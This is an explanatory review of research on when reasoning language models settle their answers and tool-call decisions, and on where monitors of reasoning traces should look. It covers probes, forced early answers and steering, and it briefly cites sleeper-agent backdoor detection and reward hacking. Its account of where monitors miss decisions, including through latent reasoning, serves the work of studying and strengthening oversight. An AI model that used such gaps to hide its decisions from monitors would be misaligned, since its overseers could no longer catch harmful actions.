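# Do the early tokens of a reasoning trace fix what an AI model does later, and where should monitors look?

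## What it means for a decision to be fixed before the reasoning ends

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers or acts. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. A reasoning trace is everything such a model produces between the prompt and its final answer or action, and researchers call it a chain of thought when it is readable text. These traces matter for AI safety because people and programs that read them may notice when a model is heading toward something harmful. Whether they notice in time depends on when the model's decision becomes fixed. That can happen before the first word of reasoning, partway through, or only at the end, and experiments have found cases of all three.

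### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the prompt and every token it has written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Each token therefore depends on all the earlier ones. The model cannot delete a token, so it can only correct a mistake later in the text.

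Within a step, the model passes information up through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes each layer as reading from a shared running vector and adding its own contribution. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model can pass information from a late layer back to an early one only through the tokens it writes, so the text serves as working memory. A long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text, but a short one does not, so a model can pick between two options in a single pass through its layers and still write several hundred words afterward. This is a good reason to expect models to settle easy choices early and hard ones later,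 though it doesn't show how hard a choice must be for a particular model to settle it late.

Some experimental models use latent reasoning, which means they feed hidden vectors back into themselves as the next input instead of writing out their reasoning in words. A monitor that reads text therefore has nothing to check until the model answers.

### Probes and steering

An activation holds thousands of numbers, too many to read by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from it. They run the model on a few hundred prompts, record the activation at one layer and one position along with what the model went on to do, and fit the classifier to predict the behavior from the activation. The natural place to look for an early decision is the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning token exists, which is called the pre-generation position.

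Probes are often scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid's team built their probe from a few contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probe identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although those prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

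A probe leaves the model untouched, but in steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the model's activations while it generates and watch whether its behaviour changes.

### Answers, decisions and plans

A model can settle early on an answer, a decision or a plan. An answer is the content of the reply, such as 17. A decision is a choice among a few actions, such as whether to call an outside tool. A plan is a route that shapes the intermediate steps. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) recounts a well-known example of a plan from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model writing verse chose the rhyme word before it wrote the line leading up to it.

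A model's plan, its answer and a yes-or-no decision can be fixed at different points, so evidence about one does not carry over to the others. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, added numbers of up to six digits. Its traces contain headings such as "Step 2: Add the tens place". At that point a reader can see the plan, but the model has not yet written the sum. A yes-or-no decision, by contrast, can be fixed without any plan.

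Carries are also easier to predict with probes than the digits of the result. Before the reasoning began, Dalton's probes predicted whether a column would receive a carry with about 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. They predicted the digits of the result no better than always guessing the most common digit.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model had already decided" can mean at least four things:

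- The decision is readable: a probe can recover it from the activations at that point.
- The trace so far is sufficient: if someone cuts the reasoning off there and demands a reply, the model's forced answer matches the one it would have reached.
- The early state is causal: it brings the decision about, so that changing the state would change the decision.
- The decision is final: nothing that comes later in the trace will change it. The place after which it no longer changes is the commitment point.

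*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's decision was readable before it began reasoning. A user asks an assistant to play the song "Baby Shark", but the assistant's only tool sets the volume. The model, Qwen3-4B, reasons for a paragraph and declines to call the tool. Before the first reasoning token, a probe had already put the probability of a tool call at 0.16.

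Now suppose the probe had only detected a mismatch between the request and the tool list. It would still predict well, because most such requests end without a tool call, but the model may not yet have concluded that it shouldn't make one. If forced to act at once, it might set the volume, because it only works out later in the trace that changing the volume plays nothing. In that case, the trace so far was not sufficient. The causal claim also fails if the model doesn't use the pattern the probe found, because pushing the activations along that pattern will change nothing. The decision may not be final either. On another run from the same prompt, the model might write that the user perhaps wants the sound turned up and call the tool, even if the probe is right nine times in ten.

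That much is hypothetical. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model towards tool calls on this prompt, it set the volume to 100 and justified doing so. This gives some support to the causal claim, but they kept adding the vector throughout generation, so the result does not show that the state before the first token caused the flip. On finality, they report that the early probe reading agreed with the reading at the end of the trace over 80% of the time, so a fair number of decisions could still have reversed.

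Other experiments show that a probe can read a value from a model's activations without finding a direction that controls the output. In Dalton's addition problems, a probe could read the carry, but steering along the probe's direction did not move the model towards the sum that a changed carry would give. Dalton tested one token and one layer at a time, so the test would miss a carry that the model spreads over several tokens or layers. The result is therefore evidence against this direction controlling the sum, but much weaker evidence against the carry having a cause somewhere in the activations. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a standard review, describes the older concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use.

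*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a model's state before it reasons can be enough to produce an answer without making that answer final. The researchers tested five ordinary instruction-following models on yes-or-no tasks. Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. On the anachronism-spotting task, probes at the pre-generation position scored 0.988 or better, but inserting reasoning with a planted mistake flipped more than half of the answers in every model. Perhaps the models would never have written such a mistake themselves. Calling an answer fixed can therefore mean that nothing the model would write on its own will change it, or that nothing at all will. The difference matters for an agent that reads web pages and tool results as it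 works.

In Dalton's addition tests, accuracy dropped partway through a worked solution and then recovered. Two training stages of Olmo-3 got 99% and 98% of sums right with no reasoning, about 20% when they had to answer after two thirds of a worked solution, and between 89 and 96% after the whole solution. Dalton warns against concluding that the model forgot the sum, since a half-finished calculation may simply pull its output towards partial results. In a related test on longer numbers, at most 18.8% of traces were stably correct by the halfway mark, whichever model wrote the trace and whichever continued it. That measure counts a model that is stably wrong as uncommitted, so it probably makes commitment look somewhat later than it is. Even so, the results show that the models could have an answer available at the start without being committed to it.

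These sums also show that a failed probe is poor evidence that a model has not decided. The model could produce the sums at the prompt, but the probes could not read their digits there. The probes were trained on fewer than 200 problems, which may well be why they failed.

A probe that predicts the answer may not be detecting a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied traces that mention several candidate answers and weigh them. Just before a wrong candidate appeared in the text, their probes identified that upcoming name 96.6% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. Someone who trained a single probe on "the answer" could mistake a word about to appear for a choice already made. Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was far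 easier to decode than the next option mentioned, even before any option had appeared in the trace. The model, task and probe all differed between the two settings, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

### Two ways for an early token to matter

Suppose the reasoning in the "Baby Shark" case opens either by saying that no tool plays music or by suggesting that the volume tool might work. Suppose the first opening is nearly always followed by a refusal and the second by a tool call. The opening then predicts the outcome, but there are two quite different explanations for this.

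The opening may express a decision that the activations already contain. Replacing it with one that favors a different decision should then have little effect, because the model will probably return to its original decision within a few sentences. Or the model may have been close to evenly balanced between decisions, and the random sampling of the opening tipped it toward one. The later text then follows the opening because every later token depends on it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by resampling, or generating many continuations from the same point and comparing where they end.

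*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) formally models the chance version and calls it "hypothesis lock-in". In this formal model, the AI model draws a first hypothesis at random, and from then on text that agrees with it is more probable than text that contradicts it. This is an idealisation, not a measurement, but there is evidence that models do follow text they could have overruled. Dalton took ten addition problems that both training stages solved without reasoning, and supplied each problem with a complete worked solution that ended in a wrong sum. The earlier stage repeated the wrong sum on all ten problems, and the later stage did so on seven.

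Small changes in a trace do not always affect the final answer, though. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues overwrote an activation just before the model named a candidate, and in 70% of cases the model named the candidate they had chosen instead of its original one. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. So a chance token can change the next few words without changing the outcome, and whether it also changes the outcome has to be tested case by case.

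If the random sampling of an early token decides what the model does, then someone who reads the prompt or the activations before that token is sampled can at best know the probability of each outcome.

### What hangs on the timing

A monitor is a person, a model or a probe that reads a trace or its activations to flag unwanted behaviour. Developers can then block the flagged output, replace it with a safer action or review it more closely, as Korbak and colleagues describe. Someone has to choose the monitoring schedule (the positions in the trace at which the monitor runs) and accept some false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful where sampling another response takes little compute.

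If decisions settle early, one probe at the pre-generation position is about the most efficient monitor available. It uses very little compute compared with reading thousands of tokens, and it can stop a harmful action before the model takes any step towards it. But the probe will miss traces that turn harmful later if decisions settle late.

The four claims are not equally important here. A monitor can raise an early alarm as long as the decision is readable, which is why Barez and colleagues accept the sleeper-agent probe as a useful detector even though it doesn't explain the mechanism. Stopping monitoring after a clean early reading is justified only if the decision is final, which is a much stronger claim. Most published probe results are evidence that early alarms can work, not that it is safe to stop monitoring early.

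The point at which the answer becomes fixed also varies between models. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena and colleagues (2026) often find a single sentence after which the answer stays the same. That sentence tends to come 13 to 23% of the way through the trace for one Gemma model, and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

The same choice can settle at different times depending on whether the model reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must choose whether to intervene or stay silent. Without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.997. With reasoning, probes did little better than a text-only baseline through most of the trace, then their AUROC rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. A developer who validated an early probe with reasoning switched off would have found it nearly perfect, and could then have deployed it on a reasoning model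 whose choice was not yet settled when the probe ran.

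## Stopping the reasoning early and asking for the answer

Interrupting a model's reasoning and asking for its answer can show when that answer settles. Lanham and colleagues introduced this test, called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to find out whether models rely on the reasoning they write. If a model gives the same answer after a tenth of its chain of thought as after all of it, the rest probably did little to produce it. Researchers have since used forced answers to save computing time, to detect reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) and to decide when a model that reasons in hidden vectors can stop.

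Forcing a single answer tests whether the trace so far is sufficient. Forcing answers at several points along the same trace also gives some evidence about when the answer became final, because researchers can see after which cut it stopped changing.

### Cutting a trace after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues force an answer after every sentence. Their procedure in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* goes as follows:

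1. They let the model write its full reasoning trace and split it into n sentences.
2. They cut the trace after sentence i, insert the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and append the words "Therefore, the final answer is" with an opening for the answer. They do this for every i from 0 (no reasoning) to n (all of it).
3. At each cut they take the model's most probable answer and check whether it is equivalent to the answer after the full trace. It doesn't matter here whether the answer is correct.
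4. They record the model's confidence p_i, which is the probability of the most likely first token of the answer.
5. They set a threshold halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full trace, p_0 + (p_n − p_0)/2. At or below the threshold, the model has made no guess. Above it, the model has made either a "mid-guess", if the answer differs from its eventual one, or a "final guess".
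6. They compute how much each sentence raised the confidence, p_i − p_(i−1), and call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary".

Here is an invented trace of five sentences that ends in the answer 17:

| Reasoning the model keeps | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | unclear | 0.20 | | no guess |
| 1 sentence | 12 | 0.70 | +0.50 | mid-guess |
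| 2 sentences | unclear | 0.30 | −0.40 | no guess |
| 3 sentences | 17 | 0.92 | +0.62 | final guess |
| 4 sentences | 17 | 0.93 | +0.01 | final guess |
| 5 sentences | 17 | 0.95 | +0.02 | final guess |

The threshold is 0.20 + (0.95 − 0.20)/2 = 0.575. The model's confidence in 12 is above it, so 12 counts as a mid-guess. The largest rise comes with sentence 3, so the boundary is sentence 3 of 5. The last two sentences change almost nothing. Scalena and colleagues call such sentences epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it.

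The largest rise in confidence doesn't have to lead to the final answer. If the confidence in 12 had been 0.85, the rise at sentence 1 would have been 0.65, and the formula would have put the boundary there, two sentences before the model arrived at 17. This must be rare, since the researchers report that confidence never fell below the threshold after the boundary in any trace they analysed.

Reading only the first token causes a more common problem. An answer of 49 can begin with the same token as 420 or 406, so a high probability for that token doesn't show which number the model will write. The researchers discarded the traces in which this happened. These were about 9% of all traces, but 57% of the Gemma model's traces on one mathematics test, where about 39 of 90 remained.

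### How sudden the change is

The experiments tested three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). On average the boundary lay closer to the middle of the trace than to the end, but it came much earlier in gemma-4-26B (13 to 23% of the way through) than in gpt-oss-20b (43 to 68%).

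The change was usually abrupt. In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The ratio in the invented trace is only about 1.2, so one sentence stands out much more in a typical real trace.

Before that sentence, the model often favoured other answers for a while. Traces from gpt-oss-20b with at least one mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. When the researchers sampled several traces for the same problem, the mid-guesses mostly recurred. In a typical pair of traces, 71% of the distinct mid-guesses appeared in both. This suggests that the mid-guesses come largely from the problem itself and less from randomness in sampling.

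Scalena and colleagues then tested whether text before the boundary matters more than text after it. They took gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, changed a share of the numbers by up to 5 in either direction, and forced a new answer. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers in the text up to the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

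The two conditions aren't quite comparable, though. The model saw only a damaged opening in the first, while in the second it saw a damaged tail after an undamaged opening that was already enough to produce the answer. Having that clean copy of the work may explain some of the difference. The answer also changed in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were wrong, so later text can still affect it. The experiment is good evidence that what the model itself writes after the boundary rarely changes the answer, but poor evidence that text inserted there couldn't change it.

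### Questions a model can answer without reasoning

Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters are sensible for studying how reasoning changes an answer, but they remove most of the cases in which the answer was available before the first token. A boundary near the midpoint is therefore an average over questions on which reasoning helped a great deal, not an estimate for all questions.

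These filters can exclude a large share of questions. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The model got 50.4% right with no reasoning and 76.8% right after a full trace. The filters above would exclude at least half of these questions.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, kept such questions in. They made three Qwen3 models answer after each sentence of reasoning and counted how often the answer changed. For Qwen3-4B, it changed on only 32% of questions, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. In about half of the traces on multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one given before the first sentence. When the model had to pick one tool from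 a list, the answer hardly ever changed, which fits the evidence that a probe can often predict tool calls before reasoning begins.

Some of this stability comes from how Datta and colleagues cleaned the data. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed and quickly changed back about three times per trace. They treat these flips as noise, and in the smoothed data they count a change only when the new answer persists for several sentences. That is reasonable, although some of the flips may have been real reconsiderations that the model then abandoned.

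Their definition of settling also leaves out confidence. Suppose the forced answer after sentence 2 of the invented trace was already 17, but with low confidence. Before any smoothing, the answer would then last change at sentence 2, one sentence earlier than the commitment boundary. Two teams could therefore report different settling points for the same trace without either making a mistake.

In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) compared easy and hard tasks on a single 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained on outputs from its larger model R1. For each trace, they recorded the fraction of sentences the model needed before its forced answer stopped changing. The most common fraction was close to 0 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, around 0.8 on school and competition mathematics, and near 0.9 on GPQA and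 AIME 2024. The paper's headline figure for mathematics is lower, at 60% of the reasoning, presumably because many traces converged well before the most common point.

Liu and Wang also tried ending the reasoning as soon as the model had given the same forced answer for a fixed number of consecutive sentences. Accuracy rose from 35.0 to 38.4% on NaturalQuestions, but fell from 91 to 55% on MATH-500 and from 73.3 to 13.3% on AIME 2024. On those two benchmarks, the model must often have repeated a wrong answer for several sentences when it would have replaced that answer later. Researchers can find the last change of answer in a finished trace, but a monitor has to work while the model is still writing, when a temporarily stable answer looks the same as a final one.

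A classifier that used the model's activations to determine when to stop did much better, with 90% accuracy on MATH-500, but it saved only 17% of the tokens, compared with 75% for the repetition rule.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces from five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length and measured the probability of each answer letter. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose gradually from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, with the fastest rise after the 60% mark. Sudden jumps like those Scalena's team found would produce this gradual rise if they happened at different points in different traces. For example, if ten traces each jump from wrong to right at a different tenth, their average accuracy rises in a straight line.

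Ballon and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasoning produced the accuracy gains, which ranged from 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points across two benchmarks. When they replaced the trace with the same number of random tokens, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the no-reasoning level. Using reasoning from a different question mostly lowered accuracy, by as much as 18.4 points. Shuffling the original tokens left a gain of 0.3 to 10.8 points. So forced answers depend on the content of the particular trace, and its length explains very little.

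On 7 to 11% of the GPQA questions, the models gave the right answer with no reasoning but a wrong one after reasoning to the end.

### Task difficulty or model family?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) link how early the answer settles in a trace to how easy the task is for the model. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from a partial trace by DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b: a probe on the activations, a forced answer, and a second language model that read the text so far and could reply that no answer was apparent yet.

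On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the beginning of the trace, while the model reading the text did so only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the answer is already available internally but the text still reads as if the question were open. They don't mean that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

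*Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the team works, gives an example of each kind. On a history question, the probe predicted the answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times. On a Python question, the probe's prediction favoured option B until step 38, when the model identified a rule of Python 3 and the prediction shifted sharply to option C.

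Averaged over all positions in the MMLU traces, a probe that pooled activations from the whole trace so far was 88% accurate, while a probe that read a single token reached at most 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A researcher who had tried only the single-token probe might have concluded that the activations didn't yet contain the answer.

The team measured performative reasoning as the difference in how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rise as the trace gets longer. A value near 0 means the two improve at the same pace.

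| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Both models score much higher on the easier test, which supports the claim about difficulty. But the two models' scores on GPQA-Diamond differ by 0.215, about as much as gpt-oss-120b's scores differ between the two tests. So even these data show a sizeable model effect on hard questions.

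The team also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. Probes could decode answers to MMLU questions earlier in the larger models, for which those questions are presumably easier. However, the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved about the same, and the 671-billion-parameter R1 differs from them in base model and training as well as size.

Scalena and colleagues disagree with the emphasis on difficulty and conclude that model family has a stronger effect. Their results give this some support. Across the four tasks, the boundary varied by 10 percentage points for gemma-4-26B and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The latest Gemma value and the earliest gpt-oss value were still 20 points apart.

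But their design probably understates the effect of difficulty. All four tasks require several steps of reasoning, and the filters removed questions that a model could answer at once, which drive the contrast in Boppana's data. Because they tested only one model per family, they also can't separate the effect of family from those of size, training or settings. Settings alone can matter, as Carlon and colleagues found with the gpt-oss models, which let users choose a level of reasoning effort. Answers from finished low- and medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than forced answers from high-effort traces cut at the same length. They attribute this mainly to the model stopping and committing to an answer sooner at lower effort.

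Measuring position as a percentage also has a problem, because the percentage depends on how much the model writes after reaching its answer. A model that reaches its answer after 300 tokens has a boundary at 15% if it then checks the answer for 1,700 tokens, but at 50% if it checks for only 300.

Data from Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, suggest that this happens in practice. They ran Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, cut each trace at several points, and sampled eight new continuations from each cut. They counted an answer as settled at the earliest cut where most of the eight reached the correct answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B settled after 25% of the trace with thinking on and 39% with it off. But the traces were about 2,878 and 698 tokens long, so the answers settled at roughly 720 and 270 tokens, which is later with thinking on despite the lower percentage.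 The low percentages for gemma-4-26B could likewise mean that it writes a lot after its answer has settled.

Wang and Zhu also report that the settling point moves from 13% of the trace on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 63% on the hardest. Some of this increase comes from how they measure settling, so it is weaker evidence for an effect of difficulty than the numbers suggest. If a model solves a hard problem in only half of its attempts, eight fresh continuations will usually not agree on the right answer until late in the trace, regardless of what is happening inside the model. The pattern is also weaker between benchmarks, with answers settling later on GPQA-Diamond than on MATH-500 in three of five model configurations and earlier in the two with thinking off.

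The best evidence that difficulty matters is probably from Liu and Wang, who held the model constant and found that the typical settling point moved from about 0 to 0.9. Difficulty seems to separate the questions a model can answer from recall from those it has to work out. For questions it has to work out, the settling point may depend more on the model and on how much it tends to write after reaching an answer. Settling the dispute would require running several models from each family on the same questions, without dropping the easy ones, and reporting positions in tokens as well as percentages.

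Hesitant wording doesn't help much with locating the boundary. In the *Reasoning Theater* experiments, traces with consistently high probe confidence contained about half as many reversals and sudden realisations as the others. But Scalena's team found that words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Such words can show that a question was hard for the model, but not whether the model has settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a study of nine models on seven benchmarks, provides similar evidence. In its step-by-step comparison, internal commitment and the written answer matched on only 61.9% of steps.

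### What a forced stop does to the model

A model rarely has to answer in the middle of a calculation, so a forced answer may differ from the one it would have reached by continuing. Wang and Zhu tested this by comparing forced answers with the answers the model reached when it kept reasoning from the same point. When Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500 were cut after the first 10%, at least six of eight continuations reached the correct answer on 70% of the problems, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%.

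One problem was the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. On another problem, whose answer is 256, the forced answer was 4, an intermediate result. The model seems to have given whatever number it had at that point.

Wang and Zhu relate the gap to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event. "The model gives the correct answer" is one such event, so for any cut

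P_free(correct) − P_forced(correct) ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced).

In the alternating sum, the left side of the inequality is close to 1, its maximum, so the appended phrase changed the model's behaviour about as much as possible. The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it gives a minimum size for the disturbance but doesn't explain it. The gap shrank from 54 points at the 10% cut to under 5 points at the 70% cut. Forced answers are therefore least trustworthy early in the trace, and they will tend to make the model's answer seem to settle later than it does.

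The evidence doesn't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that models know the answer before they can say it, because the model may have worked out the answer after the cut. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of these problems in a single attempt from the prompt, so it isn't surprising that most continuations from the 10% mark also succeed. When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens before the 10% cut with random ones, success fell by only 2.8 points. They take this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the result fits at least as well with the model going back to the question and solving it again.

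Free continuations are useful for monitoring because they show how predictable the outcome is from a given point in the trace, but a predictable outcome can still change. With thinking on, agreement among Qwen3-32B's continuations peaked at 81% halfway through the trace and fell to 68% at the 90% mark.

Ballon and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave one model's unfinished reasoning to another. They used partial traces from GPQA Diamond questions that the first model went on to answer wrongly. Given the first fifth of a trace, the second model answered correctly in 21 to 34% of cases when it had to reply at once, and in 43 to 68% when it could continue reasoning. Given the first four fifths, it recovered less often, answering correctly in 16 to 25% of cases when it had to reply at once and in 25 to 50% when it could continue.

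Researchers also can't assume that the inserted marker ends the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it partway through traces, using two published early-stopping methods on five benchmarks. QwQ-32B kept reasoning and later produced a second end marker in 34% of cases with one method and 23% with the other. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was only 1 to 3%. For a 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, the rate was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning and about 40% when the cut removed more than nine tenths. The problem is therefore worst for early cuts, which researchers need when they look for an early decision.

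Some of the apparent success of early stopping seems to come from these continuations, in which the model keeps reasoning after the supposed stop. When Koh and colleagues made the DeepSeek-related model attend more strongly to the inserted marker, most of the continuations disappeared, but accuracy on the 99 affected MATH-500 traces fell from 91.9% to 79.8%.

The procedure in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* prevents further reasoning by requiring the answer to begin right after the appended phrase. It always yields an answer, even if the model is halfway through a calculation. Asking for a direct answer in the prompt is less reliable. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) documents models that keep reasoning after being told not to. In one case, Qwen3-235B answered yes to a question and then corrected itself to no.

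Formatting can also distort the results. Ballon and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell between the 90% and 100% cuts. The model had put its answer in a box in 27% of its traces, and this formatting biased the one-letter readout towards option A.

When Carlon and colleagues replayed completed reasoning and forced an answer, it matched the model's own answer in 98.3 to 100% of cases. Forced answers from an unfinished trace can't be checked this way, because the model hasn't yet given an answer to compare them with. Carlon and colleagues say their forced answers measure which answer is available at a given point, and explicitly state that they don't measure when the model decided.

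The method also requires a task with a single answer. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents that use tools over many steps, and they note that a commitment boundary may not exist for such agents or may look quite different. The tool-selection test by Datta and colleagues comes closest, but their model made only a single choice of one tool.

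## Reading and shifting the decision before the first reasoning token

Forced answers interrupt the model and are least reliable near the start of the trace, whereas probes can read the model's activations without interrupting it. Much of the evidence that reasoning models decide before they reason comes from probes applied just before the first reasoning token, and from steering experiments that test whether what the probes find has any effect.

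### Probes, directions and steering

Let x be the activation at one layer and at the pre-generation position. A logistic probe multiplies each number in x by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p:

p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives p = 0.5 and a total of 3 gives 0.95. The reading of 0.16 in the "Baby Shark" case corresponds to a total of about −1.66. To train the probe, researchers label each recorded run with y = 1 if the model called a tool and y = 0 if it didn't. They then adjust the weights to make this penalty small on average:

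−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The data are activations from runs of both kinds, each paired with what the model went on to do, so nobody has to know what the model should have done.

A difference-of-means direction uses the same data but needs no training. Researchers average the activations that came before tool calls (μ₊), average those that came before other replies (μ₋), and subtract:

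v = μ₊ − μ₋

They can use v as a probe by measuring how closely a new activation points in the same direction. They can also steer with it, by adding it to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away from one. Besides v, steering requires a layer, a set of token positions and some test prompts that were not used to compute v.

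Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) before tool calls and (1, 1) before other replies. Then v is (2, 0). Steering with α = 1 turns an activation of (1.2, 0.8) into (3.2, 0.8), which is close to the average before tool calls.

Steering also changes the output of a probe at the same place, because w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v). If α(w · v) is positive, the probe will give a higher probability of a tool call whatever the model does next, so the higher probability isn't evidence that the decision changed. To tell whether it did, researchers have to look at the model's behaviour and compare the effect of v with that of other vectors of the same length.

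### Tool calls in two reasoning models

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the model can call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the available tools can't help. The team reduced these options to calling a tool or not. They built the second benchmark from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combining simple requests that a tool can satisfy with requests that none of the available tools fit.

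The researchers trained separate probes for a range of layers and for nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it. Before the reasoning began, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Probe performance was clearly worse about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered and was almost perfect by the end. A supplementary test on gpt-oss-20b found the same dip and recovery, although early probe readings agreed with the final ones less often for this model.

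The team suggests that the dip may come from the reasoning, which introduces uncertainty as the model checks its choice. The dip could also come from where the probes read. The last token of the prompt is nearly always the same piece of formatting, while the point 5% into a trace falls on a different word each time, so a probe there has to separate the decision from information about that word. Boppana's team found that a probe on a single token missed most of what a probe on the whole trace could recover, so the information may still be present at positions that these probes didn't read. The recovery at the end is unsurprising, because by then the model has usually written what it is about to do.

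For the steering tests, the team computed v at the pre-generation position and added it both while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated. Each test used 100 held-out prompts on which the unsteered model had made the opposite choice. The abstract gives the range of flipped decisions as 7 to 79%. At the highest strengths, with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
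|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true or false, and it flipped no decisions. This is good evidence that the tool-call vector has a specific effect, and that the size of the vector alone doesn't explain the flips. But the control would come out the same if v meant "the tools suit this request", so it doesn't establish that v represents a decision.

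Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on than with it off. With reasoning off, the same steering strengths prevented 18% of calls and induced 29% on When2Call, and prevented 20% and induced 27% on BFCL. This is weak evidence against the view that steering changes a decision the model has already made at the prompt, because reasoning should then make no difference or give the model a chance to recover. A more natural explanation is that steering adds the vector hundreds of times over a long trace, and each steered sentence influences the next. The two modes may differ in other ways too, so I'd treat this as suggestive.

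The lengths of the unsteered traces are consistent with this. In all eight groups (two models, two benchmarks, two directions), the unsteered model had reasoned for longer on the prompts whose decisions flipped. For example, among the When2Call prompts on which Qwen3-4B was steered toward a tool call, the original traces averaged 420 tokens where the decision flipped and 158 where it did not. The flipped decisions may have been closer to begin with, or the longer traces may have given steering more tokens to act on.

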